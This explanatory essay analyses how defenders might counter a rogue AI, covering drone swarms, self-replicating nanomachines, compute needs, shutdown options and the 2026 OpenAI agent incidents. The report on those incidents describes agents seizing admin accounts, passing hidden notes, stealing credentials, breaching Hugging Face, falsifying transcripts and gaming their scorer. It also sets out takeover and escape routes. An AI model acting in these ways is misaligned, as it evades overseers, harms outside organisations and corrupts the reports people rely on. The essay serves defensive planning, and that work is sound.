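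### Whether swarms favour attack or defence

A swarm is a large group of drones that coordinate with each other, with little or no human control. Attackers have an advantage because they choose where to send it. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 drones, a defender has 100 sites to protect, and each interceptor stops one drone. If the attack comes without warning, the defender needs 1,000 interceptors at every site, or 100,000 in total. If there is enough warning for ten neighbouring sites to help each other, each site needs only 100, or 10,000 in total.

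Early detection therefore greatly reduces the number of interceptors defenders need, but faster drones reduce this benefit. If a drone flies at 400 km/h instead of 180 and is detected at the same distance, defenders have less than half as much warning, and the area from which interceptors can arrive in time shrinks to about a fifth.

Defenders have advantages too. Small drones carry small charges and cannot fly far, so walls, roofs and nets can stop many of them. An attacker who wanted to kill everyone would also need a great many drones. At a million a day, it would take about 22 years to reach one for each person on Earth, although a drone that survived could attack again.

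The scenario in *AI 2027* includes insect-sized killer drones by 2029. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin suggests that people could defend themselves with similar machines, as they do in the scenario with bird-sized drones.

Numbers matter a great deal when defenders use drones to fight drones. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of battles in which every fighter can aim at any enemy. In this model, a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so a side outnumbered three to one needs fighters nine times as effective to break even. Real battles are more complicated, and defenders behind walls can do better than the model predicts. But in a long war between drone swarms, the side with more factories would have a large advantage.

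The offence-defence balance for drones therefore depends on the kind of attack. Surprise favours the attacker in a single strike on a few exposed targets, such as parked bombers. Warning, shelter and cheap interceptors could make repeated small attacks much less effective, as Ukraine's experience suggests. In a war like the one Kokotajlo imagines between France and Consensus-1, good sensors would let the French see an attack coming, but they would still need enough interceptors to stop it.

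## Detecting and stopping self-replicating nanotechnology

A drone army needs factories, which defenders can look for. In Yudkowsky's takeover story, the AI instead uses a replicator that needs only sunlight and air. A rogue AI would have to make only a few such machines, which would then make the rest.

### What molecular nanotechnology would be

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of manufacturing in which tiny machines build things by putting each molecule in a chosen place. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the idea to the public. Most of what scientists now call nanotechnology is far less ambitious. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy explains that carbon nanotubes and DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold into planned shapes) count as nanotechnology but do not let anyone manufacture large objects to order.

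Living cells are closer to what Drexler had in mind. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, an account by supporters of the technology, gives the example of a tree, whose molecular machines turn carbon dioxide and water into leaves, wood and more machinery. But cells work with soft parts that bump into each other in water, while Drexler's machines would have stiff parts, perhaps of diamond, and would hold each molecule in position. These machines might be tougher than any microbe, and immune systems have never had to fight anything like them.

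Self-replicating nanomachines appear in takeover stories because they could multiply so fast. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) estimates that the smallest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed replication, the descendants of a single replicator could consume all life on Earth in about two hours.

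### How far laboratories have come

Building with single molecules is awkward because everything sticks together. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the physicist titotal compares it to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then ripping your hand away.

In the early 2000s, Freitas and Ralph Merkle helped start a project to develop commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty, gave up on diamond after ten months, having produced a few blurry images. By 2023, when titotal wrote about it, the project had not placed even a few carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

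Researchers have since made progress on silicon, which is easier to work with. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduced a method in which specially made molecules stand on a surface, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms. A microscope lowers a silicon chip until one of these pairs bonds to it, then pulls the chip away.

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert et al., 2026) reports using this method to draw an X from nine pairs of atoms and to join pairs into four-atom chains. Between 84% and 97% of attempts succeeded, depending on the step. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin et al., 2026) describes removing about ten silicon atoms to make an L.

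Eighteen atoms is about one four-millionth of the number in Freitas's smallest replicator. The carbon work also took place in a vacuum at −269°C, with a large microscope making every movement. If each transfer had a 93% chance of success, fewer than one in a thousand runs of 100 transfers would finish without a mistake. Some mistakes can be corrected, since Blue and colleagues removed a stray atom. All these researchers have worked for CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that wants to sell the technology. The company keeps the data behind Blue and colleagues' results private, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

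### Whether AI could solve the rest quickly

In 2023, titotal expected such machines to take at least 60 years at the pace of research then, if anyone ever built them. Part of the argument was that placing a pair of carbon atoms seemed too hard, and the silicon experiments have since weakened that part. But a replicator would also have to gather its own materials, power itself, move around and keep its sticky tools from fusing together.

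*grey goo is unlikely* repeats the chemist Richard Smalley's 2003 objection to Drexler that controlling a reaction this precisely takes "something very much like an enzyme". The new tools are much simpler than enzymes, so Smalley seems to have been wrong about at least some reactions. But the tools work on a clean, frozen surface, and a replicator loose in the world would have to cope with water, air and dirt.

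In the comments on titotal's post, Kokotajlo argued that what mattered was whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem within a few years, not the pace of human research. He guessed that the chance was about 50%. He thought the machines would probably not be made of diamond, since some other material would be good enough and easier to use. titotal agreed that something more impressive than bacteria was almost certainly possible, but still doubted that the AIs could build it so soon. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up the 50% figure and suspected that titotal had done the same.

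They disagreed mainly about experiments. titotal thought that an AI relying on human laboratory staff would have to work at human speed, and that an automated laboratory would take people years to build. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could direct people's hands, and that an automated laboratory might take only a year or two. However, he was imagining AIs with an "obedient human nation of servants". An AI that commands a whole nation has already escaped containment, so his argument applies less to one still in hiding. He accepted that working in secret would probably be significantly harder.

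### Whether the experiments could stay hidden

A rogue AI could hide the work most easily by doing nearly all of it in simulation, but the silicon experiments suggest that this approach might have limits. When the microscope pulls the chip away, one of several bonds has to break. Blue and colleagues calculated that two of them were almost equally strong, so they could not predict from the calculation which would break. In 197 trials on bare silicon, the carbon pair stayed on the chip 107 times.

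Theory was more useful for the next step. The researchers predicted that replacing one germanium atom in the tool with carbon would make it pull silicon atoms out instead, and the new tool did so in all 163 trials. A superintelligence might make many more good predictions like this. But a replicator would depend on very many different reactions, and a few wrong predictions could stop it from working.

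Some experiments therefore seem unavoidable, but they would be hard to spot from outside. They need vacuum chambers, cooling equipment and scanning microscopes, which many universities own, and they would involve few lorry deliveries and give off little heat. Defenders would do better to track specialised instruments and orders for unusual molecules. A rogue AI might not need a secret laboratory if a lawful company let it run the research. The Canadian government helps to fund CBN's work, and an AI running a similar project could explain every experiment as progress towards faster computers.

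In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI orders biological molecules from commercial laboratories and uses them to build its first machines, so it doesn't need microscopes. titotal doubts that biological machines would make the later chemistry any easier. If they did, the companies filling the orders would be in a good position to notice.

### The heat of a replicating swarm

Freitas mainly argues that escaped replicators that eat living things would release heat, so fast ones would be detectable and slow ones would leave time to respond. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, had several concerns about Freitas's paper but thanked him for bringing numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them.

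He estimates that there are 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter, and that turning each kilogram into replicators would release 100 megajoules (MJ) of heat, about five times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. If the Earth warmed by 4°C, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ more watts into space. Replicators that kept warming below that limit would need

(5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 10⁸ J/kg) / 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 20 months, to consume everything. Freitas chose 4°C as roughly the warming that climate scientists would notice immediately. They can detect much less than that, so he was being generous to the replicators.

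Machines that copy themselves quickly would soon reach the same limit. In one of his examples, replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds have consumed only 0.001% of living matter when their heat starts to slow them, and they need about seven more months to consume the rest. But this example allows the planet's average temperature to reach 27°C, compared with about 15°C today, and that heat alone would kill a great many people.

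The result depends heavily on the 100 MJ figure. Drexler has suggested that nearly perfect machines might release only 0.1 MJ per kilogram, which would cut the time by a factor of 1,000.

| Heat released per kilogram | Time if Earth warms by 4°C | Time if Earth warms to the boiling point of water |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ | About 20 months | About 12 days |
| 10 MJ | About 2 months | About 28 hours |
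| 1 MJ | About 6 days | About 3 hours |
| 0.1 MJ | About 14 hours | About 17 minutes |

Freitas knows of no design that could reach the bottom row. After billions of years of evolution, life on Earth uses about 38 MJ to capture each kilogram of carbon, so he doubts early replicators would do much better.

The heat argument also assumes that the replicators consume living things. The replicators Yudkowsky describes would run on sunlight, which warms the Earth anyway, so they would add little heat. Freitas considers floating machines of this kind separately and finds that they could be detected because they would dim the sun. If defenders noticed when the machines blocked 1% of sunlight, they would have only three and a half hours before the sky went dark.

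Dust counters that could recognise the replicators at a hundred-millionth of their final mass would extend the warning to about 14 hours. These times assume that the attacker releases replicators in many places at once, because the wind would take about a month to spread them from a single site. The shade would slow their growth, so defenders could still clear the air afterwards if they had the means.

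### A weapon aimed only at people

An AI that only wanted to get rid of humans would have no reason to consume the rest of the biosphere. Freitas describes an attack in which replicators multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and start killing. In his model, they bore through the body's tissues, and 42 grams could kill a person in one second, or about 0.14 grams in a day. At the slower rate, killing eight billion people would take roughly 1,100 tonnes of replicators, about a billionth of the mass in the scenario where they consume the biosphere. Other ways of killing might need even less.

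At 100 MJ per kilogram, making 1,100 tonnes over a year would release about 3.6 megawatts of heat, around a third as much as the hidden robot factory that draws ten megawatts. Defenders might find that heat if it all came from one building. Freitas recommends watching the whole planet with infrared satellites, which could spot a sudden hot patch but would miss replicators growing in soil across several continents.

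Only one part of his argument holds up. Replicators need time and materials to multiply, so defenders who took enough samples could find them before they attacked. He imagines doing this sampling with about 100 billion microscopic machines in every human body, which would check each cell once a day. Defenders would therefore need technology as advanced as the weapon before they could look for it.

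Hostile replicators do not exist, so nobody has tested a detector for them. Metagenomic sequencing would not find them because, unlike mirror life, they would have no genetic material. Microscopes might, but a litre of seawater contains about a billion bacteria of roughly the same size. High-efficiency air filters should trap particles as large as Freitas's floating replicators, even if nobody has identified them. However, a machine that can bore through flesh might also get through a filter.

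### Active shields

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed building "active shields", machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells attack germs. Unlike an immune system, a shield would face enemies designed to defeat it, so he wanted its builders to develop both the attacks and the defences in the laboratory first. He returned to this idea in his 2019 plan for a prepared world.

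Freitas thinks defenders would have several advantages. They could build their machines in advance, and those machines would not have to hide or copy themselves. Breaking a complicated machine also takes less effort than building one. If a defensive machine takes time *d* to find and disable a replicator, and a replicator takes time *r* to copy itself, the defenders can stop the swarm from growing with a fleet that weighs at least *d*/*r* times as much as the swarm.

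Suppose replicators copy themselves every 1,000 seconds. If defensive machines take 100 seconds to deal with each one, a fleet weighing a tenth as much as the swarm would be enough. If each one takes 10,000 seconds because it is hard to find, the fleet would have to weigh ten times as much as the swarm. Freitas thinks that once the replicators stop copying themselves and start killing, preparation is the only thing that still fully helps the defenders.

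The computer scientist Bill Joy objected in 2000 that a shield could malfunction like a faulty immune system and attack the living things it was supposed to protect. Freitas and Merkle argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that effective defences should be feasible but would take significant effort. They add that attempts to ban the research would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible people who might build defences.

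An article on the website Nanotechnology Now warns that waiting to confirm an alarm could be fatal, but that letting software decide risks a computer error or a malicious machine. The danger of letting software decide is especially serious with a rogue AI at large, because an AI that captured the shield would have a worldwide fleet of microscopic weapons without having to build one. Using defensive machines that could not copy themselves would limit the damage, but the AI would still have a great many of them.

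*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, proposes a decentralised network, which would be harder to capture than a single shield. But to specify what its monitors should report, the designers would have to describe machines that nobody has seen. They might do better to list suspicious activities instead, such as any machine copying itself outside a sealed laboratory.

Replicators would also make it more dangerous for one country to be ready before the others, because even a short head start could be decisive. If a stockpile doubled every hour, one kilogram could in principle become more than 16,000 tonnes in a day.

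## Hardening computers, finding the rogue AI and shutting it down

A rogue AI would have to run on computers, whether it relied on replicators, germs, drones or persuasion. If defenders could find those computers and switch them off, they would not need to know which weapon the AI had chosen. Secure software would help by making it harder for the AI to break into new machines.

### What a rogue AI needs to keep running

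A large model needs specialised chips with plenty of memory, but a rogue AI with a trillion weights could still run in an ordinary office. At one byte per weight, it would fill a terabyte, and 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips have just enough memory to hold that. With their cooling, the chips would use about 25 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes. At $2.50 an hour per chip, they would cost about $350,000 a year to rent.

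A large population of copies would be much harder to hide. Suppose each chip can run 20 copies at once. The 16 chips would run 320 copies, about the number of employees at a medium-sized company, but a million copies would need 50,000 chips. Those chips would cost about $1.1 billion a year and use nearly 80 megawatts, eight times the power of the hidden robot factory that a monitoring fleet might look for.

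| What the AI needs | What could expose it | How defenders could cut it off | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records and cloud companies' customer lists | Close the account or seize the chips | Stolen computers appear under their owners' names |
| Power | Electricity meters and heat | Disconnect the building | A small installation looks like any other business |
| Money | Bank transfers and unexplained income | Freeze the accounts | Human allies can hold money for the AI |
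| Network access | Large uploads and odd connections | Block or slow the connection | Its traffic mixes with everyone else's |

Satellites can find a data centre big enough to run a million copies of an AI, and owners rarely try to hide one. But satellite images don't show what the chips inside are computing. An AI that had taken over part of a lawful data centre might use no more electricity than the work it replaced. Defenders would need reliable records from inside the building showing what each chip was running and who was paying for it.

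Developers could also make it harder for an AI to leave their computers. Copying a terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. If a developer let the machines that hold the weights send out only 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy would take 100 days. However, an AI that can act over the internet from its developer's computers may not need to leave.

### Whether AI can copy and sustain itself

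Researchers at Fudan University in China reported in December 2024 that two openly available models could copy themselves on the computer that was running them. One succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The researchers had given the models tools and told them to replicate, so the experiment tested whether they could copy themselves, not whether they would try without being told to. Copying itself on the same computer is also much easier for a model than surviving in the outside world.

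The UK AI Security Institute tested more of the necessary skills in *RepliBench* (2025). It divided replication into getting resources, copying the weights out, installing them on new computers and staying there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 types of task, but on only nine in the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running.

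Models have improved a lot since then, so those weaknesses may have shrunk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gave themselves administrator accounts on its research systems and used an outside account to store stolen credentials. When Dawn Song's team tested peer preservation, models copied another model's weights to protect it. These cases cover several of the steps a model would need to support itself for months on computers it pays for, but neither shows a model doing so.

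A rogue AI may struggle to pay for those computers. With 20 copies on a chip that costs $2.50 an hour, each copy has to earn at least 12.5 cents an hour. That would be easy if customers paid anything like human wages, but if thousands of lawful businesses offered the same AI labour, competition would push the price down towards the cost of the chips, in line with Barak's argument about a world full of AI. The rogue would then need to steal money or computing power, which would mean getting past software security.

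### Buterin's claim about the endgame

Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence, though many security experts think attackers will always find a way in. His reasoning is that developers can examine their software before anyone else sees it. With an AI good enough to find bugs, or to prove mathematically that the code meets its specification, they could remove the flaws before release. An attacker with the same AI would then find nothing to exploit.

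He also points to a long decline in bugs per 1,000 lines of the best-made code, and to wider use of sandboxes, which confine a program so that a flaw in it does less damage. The decline in bugs is weak evidence, because he took the figures from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. His argument about who gets to look for bugs first is stronger, but it depends on good bug-finding AI being openly available. He concedes that an attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would find many flaws at first.

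Buterin expects some bugs to survive in the long run, because developers may misunderstand what people want a program to do and may use AI to write more software instead of safer software. He doesn't think either problem would affect the systems that keep people alive. But those systems also have to do what people want, which can be complicated. A hospital's software must let the right doctor see a patient's records in an emergency and keep everyone else out. Proving that the code matches its specification doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

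Developers would have to find nearly every flaw. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and the developer's AI finds 99% of them. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of the ten remaining flaws, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the developer's AI finds 99.9%, only one flaw remains and the attacker's chance falls to 10%. Independent layers of protection would lower that chance further.

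*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes a paper from RAND, an American research organisation, that argues people can design practical safeguards for critical American systems against a future superintelligence. The article adds that such safeguards would protect people from an obedient AI working for a criminal or a hostile state.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

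In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered automated systems that searched widely used open-source software for flaws the organisers had planted. Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. This kind of work is becoming cheap, at an average of about $152 per task, but the systems left about a third of the planted flaws unfixed.

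Outside a competition, somebody also has to check each fix and install it everywhere the software runs. Suppose AI tools report 1,000 real flaws a month and the software's maintainers can fix 600. After six months, 2,400 known flaws will remain unfixed. If a rogue AI gets that list, or finds the same flaws itself, better bug finding will have helped the attacker before the defenders.

OpenAI had this problem in July 2026. Its agents got software through a package server developed by JFrog, and on 6 July OpenAI reported a flaw in the server to JFrog. By 9 July its agents had reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same program. Ten days later, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to take control of another machine. Buterin's endgame may still arrive, but even a leading AI company had not yet reached it.

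Several of the agents' successes also needed no bug. According to OpenAI, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Bug-free code would not have stopped it from using them. Defenders would need to issue credentials that expire quickly and work only for a narrow purpose, and to detect when they are used in unusual ways. AI could search for exposed credentials as well as bugs, but people would keep making new mistakes.

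### How defenders noticed the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face followed two months of warnings. In May, OpenAI agents in separate training runs began leaving each other notes on the package server, and some reached the internet. An internal team saw part of this. In late June, agents took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised against stopping the test, saying it was unnecessary. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents crashed it, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

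By the following evening, agents had found another way to leave notes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

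| Incident | Who noticed first | Delay before notice | Delay before public disclosure | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents share notes and reach the internet during training, from mid-May | An internal OpenAI team | About two weeks | About three months | Changes to the server in July, until agents found another route |
| Agents take control of the package server, 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | One day | Up to two months | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July |
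| Agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | A few days at most | Five days by Hugging Face, ten by OpenAI | Hugging Face closed the flaws and removed the intruders |
| Agents attack OpenAI's own systems, 9–19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Up to ten days | About four weeks | OpenAI stopped the tests and rebuilt the affected systems |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, have said their models hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's cases dated back to April. The company disclosed them on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest one.

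Hugging Face was the quickest to respond. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI sorted through its security records and connected the signals that revealed the break-in. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

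The company first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the records contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Defenders would do better to arrange access to less restricted models before an emergency. Developers could verify defenders' identities and give them these models early, perhaps weeks before anyone else. That would give defenders a small lead in finding flaws, provided that nobody stole their access.

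It took longer to work out who was responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing which AI was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating what they had thought was a separate problem. Two of the credentials matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

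Governments would need to know who or what was behind a larger attack before they could respond to it. In a RAND exercise, participants played senior American officials facing a worldwide cyberattack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes working out who was responsible as a key need in shaping an international response. According to RAND's full report, the players did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack until about a week of game time had passed.

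### What a stronger AI might do differently

OpenAI's delays were partly due to human decisions. Its tools detected the June break-in within a day, but staff treated it as a problem with one test. Stopping the tests then might have prevented the July attack. More sensitive monitoring would have helped little unless staff had also known when to act on an alarm.

OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a suspicious event, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. These rules are sensible because pausing a test does little harm. But OpenAI made the claim about its monitor after learning exactly what the agents had done, and a stronger AI might not write its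 plans down.

The agents also made little effort to avoid the security team. They crashed a server and left thousands of messages where investigators could find them. But they tried to hide evidence from the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated falsely recorded some of an agent's actions. The false entries were small, but a more capable AI could make this kind of deception much worse. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and they say the AI was often unreliable.

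Axios reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Defenders should therefore keep some records on systems that the monitored AI cannot reach or change.

The known incidents are a biased sample because unnoticed intrusions go unreported. They show that fairly careless agents can get out and that ordinary security work can remove them. They are much weaker evidence about an AI that is careful, knows what defenders look for and is willing to wait. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might also be the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

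### RAND's study of extinction

A rogue AI that escaped would still have to turn its access to computers into physical harm. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a 2025 study of whether an AI could use nuclear weapons, germs or climate change to kill everyone. The team set aside whether an AI would want to do this. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this.

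Vermeer describes the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

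Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, whereas people could survive ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles. To make that much gas, an AI would have to run a huge chemical industry. Inspectors would have a good chance of catching this, unless officials had approved it as they approved the factories in *AI 2027*.

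The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- It would have to adopt extinction as a goal.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing.
- It would have to keep operating after the people who maintained its power and machines were gone.

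Hardened computers would make it more difficult for a rogue AI to seize weapons and factories, and keeping people in charge of power stations would make it harder for the AI to survive alone. But avoiding extinction is only the lowest standard of containment. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident.

### Three ways to fight an AI that has spread everywhere

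Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a much later stage, when a rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will and is about to cause a catastrophe. He looks only at technical measures with worldwide reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice. He does not estimate their chances of success numerically, but concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

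| Measure | What it would cost | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions | Severe damage to power and communications, and perhaps nuclear war | Buildings protect computers, and each explosion covers a limited area |
| Internet shutdown | Severe disruption to finance, industry and emergency services | The network has too many routes, and copies of the AI would keep running |
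| Software that uses up the rogue's computing power | Lost computing power, and a program that people might be unable to stop | The rogue might adapt faster and remove it |
| AI that hunts and deletes the rogue | The risk of creating a second rogue | Restraints that keep it safe might make it too weak |

A nuclear explosion at the right height creates a pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. But the pulse is close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land at that strength would take about 150 explosions. Even then, nobody knows how many computers would fail. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulse could leave people without electricity while the AI kept running on shielded machines. Other nuclear powers might also mistake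 the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very expensive. World economic output is about $315 billion a day, so a shutdown that cut it by a fifth would cost more than $60 billion a day. People would also have to coordinate the rest of their response without the internet.

The internet has no central off switch. One way to disrupt it would be to disable the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are headquartered in the United States, and the other three are in allied countries. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but Vermeer points out that this system exists for people's convenience and an AI could manage without it. Stopping the companies that carry most long-distance traffic would do more, but many of them are outside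 the United States.

Physically cutting connections would be slower. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and smaller networks would still carry some traffic. The disruption could help if the AI needed fast connections to coordinate its copies, but the copies would survive.

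Byrnes thinks specialised software is relatively more likely to work, although nobody has built it. A hunting AI could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue might have to gather computing power from hacked machines. But the hunting AI would have to break into other people's computers and act without waiting for permission, and he doubts that people would trust an AI enough to allow that. It might also delete harmless programs or damage the computers it was trying to clean.

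### Smaller shutdowns and the copies left behind

Vermeer excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because he is looking for global options. He suggests that local measures would be better where defenders can identify specific targets. If a rogue AI still depends on ten known buildings, power companies can stop most of its activity without taking hospitals and banks offline. This is a reason to act early, and to decide in advance who can order a shutdown, what evidence they need and how to keep essential services running.

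OpenAI's experience suggests that cleaning up could take much longer than ordering a shutdown. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, the company believed it had shut down all work involving the main family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from that family. These models were on OpenAI's own systems, which its staff had every right to search. A government searching for copies on other people's computers in dozens of countries would have a far harder job.

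An AI can also leave behind things that others can use. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access. So besides deleting the rogue's copies, defenders would have to replace every credential it might have seen and rebuild the machines it had entered.

Searches would have to remove copies faster than the rogue could make them. If the number of copies grows by a factor *g* between searches and each search removes a share *s* of them, the number falls only if

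*g*(1 − *s*) < 1.

If copies double between searches, each search has to remove more than half of them for the total to fall. Starting from 1,000 copies, searches that each removed 90% would leave 100, then 20, then 4. If they removed only 40%, the number would grow.

The formula assumes that every copy has some chance of being found, but a copy on an unplugged drive uses no power, sends no traffic and fits in a pocket. It can't run until somebody connects it to suitable chips, so defenders who could not find the drive would have to keep watching such chips, possibly for years after the last active copy was gone.

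## How large a lead defenders could absorb and whether defences would be built in time

Defenders can install a software fix in days, but filters, sewage laboratories and drone sensors can take years to build. If defenders' AI is some months behind the rogue's, they also start late. Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson disagree about whether defenders could still finish in time.

### Whether six months is too much

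Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably too much and hopes rivals will be within three months of the leader. But he also expects a company to fall more than three months behind just by doing the extra work needed to align its AI. So even if the companies started level, the one with trustworthy AI could end up too far behind.

Davidson replied that "a 6 month delay seems fine". He expects both the rollout of physical infrastructure and an AI takeover to take years. A company that solved alignment late could therefore still help, which he considers a reason not to merge all the leading companies into one project.

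Each could be right, depending on how long the attack takes to prepare. Suppose a rogue AI needs *P* months to prepare, defenders need *I* months to install whatever would stop it, and they can't begin until their own AI is good enough to help, *L* months after the rogue. They finish after *L* + *I* months, so they are in time only if

*L* < *P* − *I*.

If they had already done *H* months of the installation, they could absorb a lead of up to *P* − *I* + *H*.

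In *AI 2027*, about 30 months pass between late 2027 and the attack in mid-2030. If defenders needed 18 months to install their defences, they could absorb a lead of 12 months, and Davidson would be right that they could absorb one of six months. But if robots let both sides build five times as fast, the attack would take six months to prepare and the defences 3.6 months to install, so defenders could absorb a lead of only 2.4 months.

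| Situation | Rogue's preparation | Installation still to do | Largest lead defenders could absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides build at ordinary speed | 30 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Robots make both sides five times as fast | 6 months | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
| The rogue's weapon needs little construction | 6 months | 18 months | None |
| The same weapon, but defenders started 15 months early | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |

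Faster construction therefore doesn't necessarily help defenders, even when they benefit from it as much as the rogue does, because it reduces the time they have to spare while their AI still arrives six months late.

Davidson's reply is also weaker if an AI could make a germ in existing laboratories, since that might take much less building than filters for a whole country. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations could not kill everyone without losing its electricity, so it might have to wait until robots could replace them. It could, however, use a smaller epidemic to weaken governments that opposed it.

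### What six months means when AI improves quickly

Defenders who are six months behind also have a weaker AI for the whole contest, and the gap is larger when progress is faster. If AI's abilities on some measure double every year, an AI with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable on that measure as the defenders' AI, compared with 64 times if they double every month.

In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed that going from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take between a few months and a year. If it took six months, defenders six months behind would only just have fully automated their own research when the rogue became superintelligent, and defenders three months behind would be halfway through the transition. If the transition took five years, a six-month lead would be only a tenth of it, and the defenders' AI would probably understand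 most of what the rogue could do.

### How close rivals were in 2026

The leading developers are close together by the usual public measures. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a model has typically kept it for about seven weeks.

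Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put their average lag at around three months in October 2025, and a later estimate for 2026 put it at four. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on cybersecurity as Anthropic models from November 2025 and February 2026. AISI's earlier, unpublished tests had found a gap of six to ten months.

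| Comparison | Gap | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability, from January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months | AISI |
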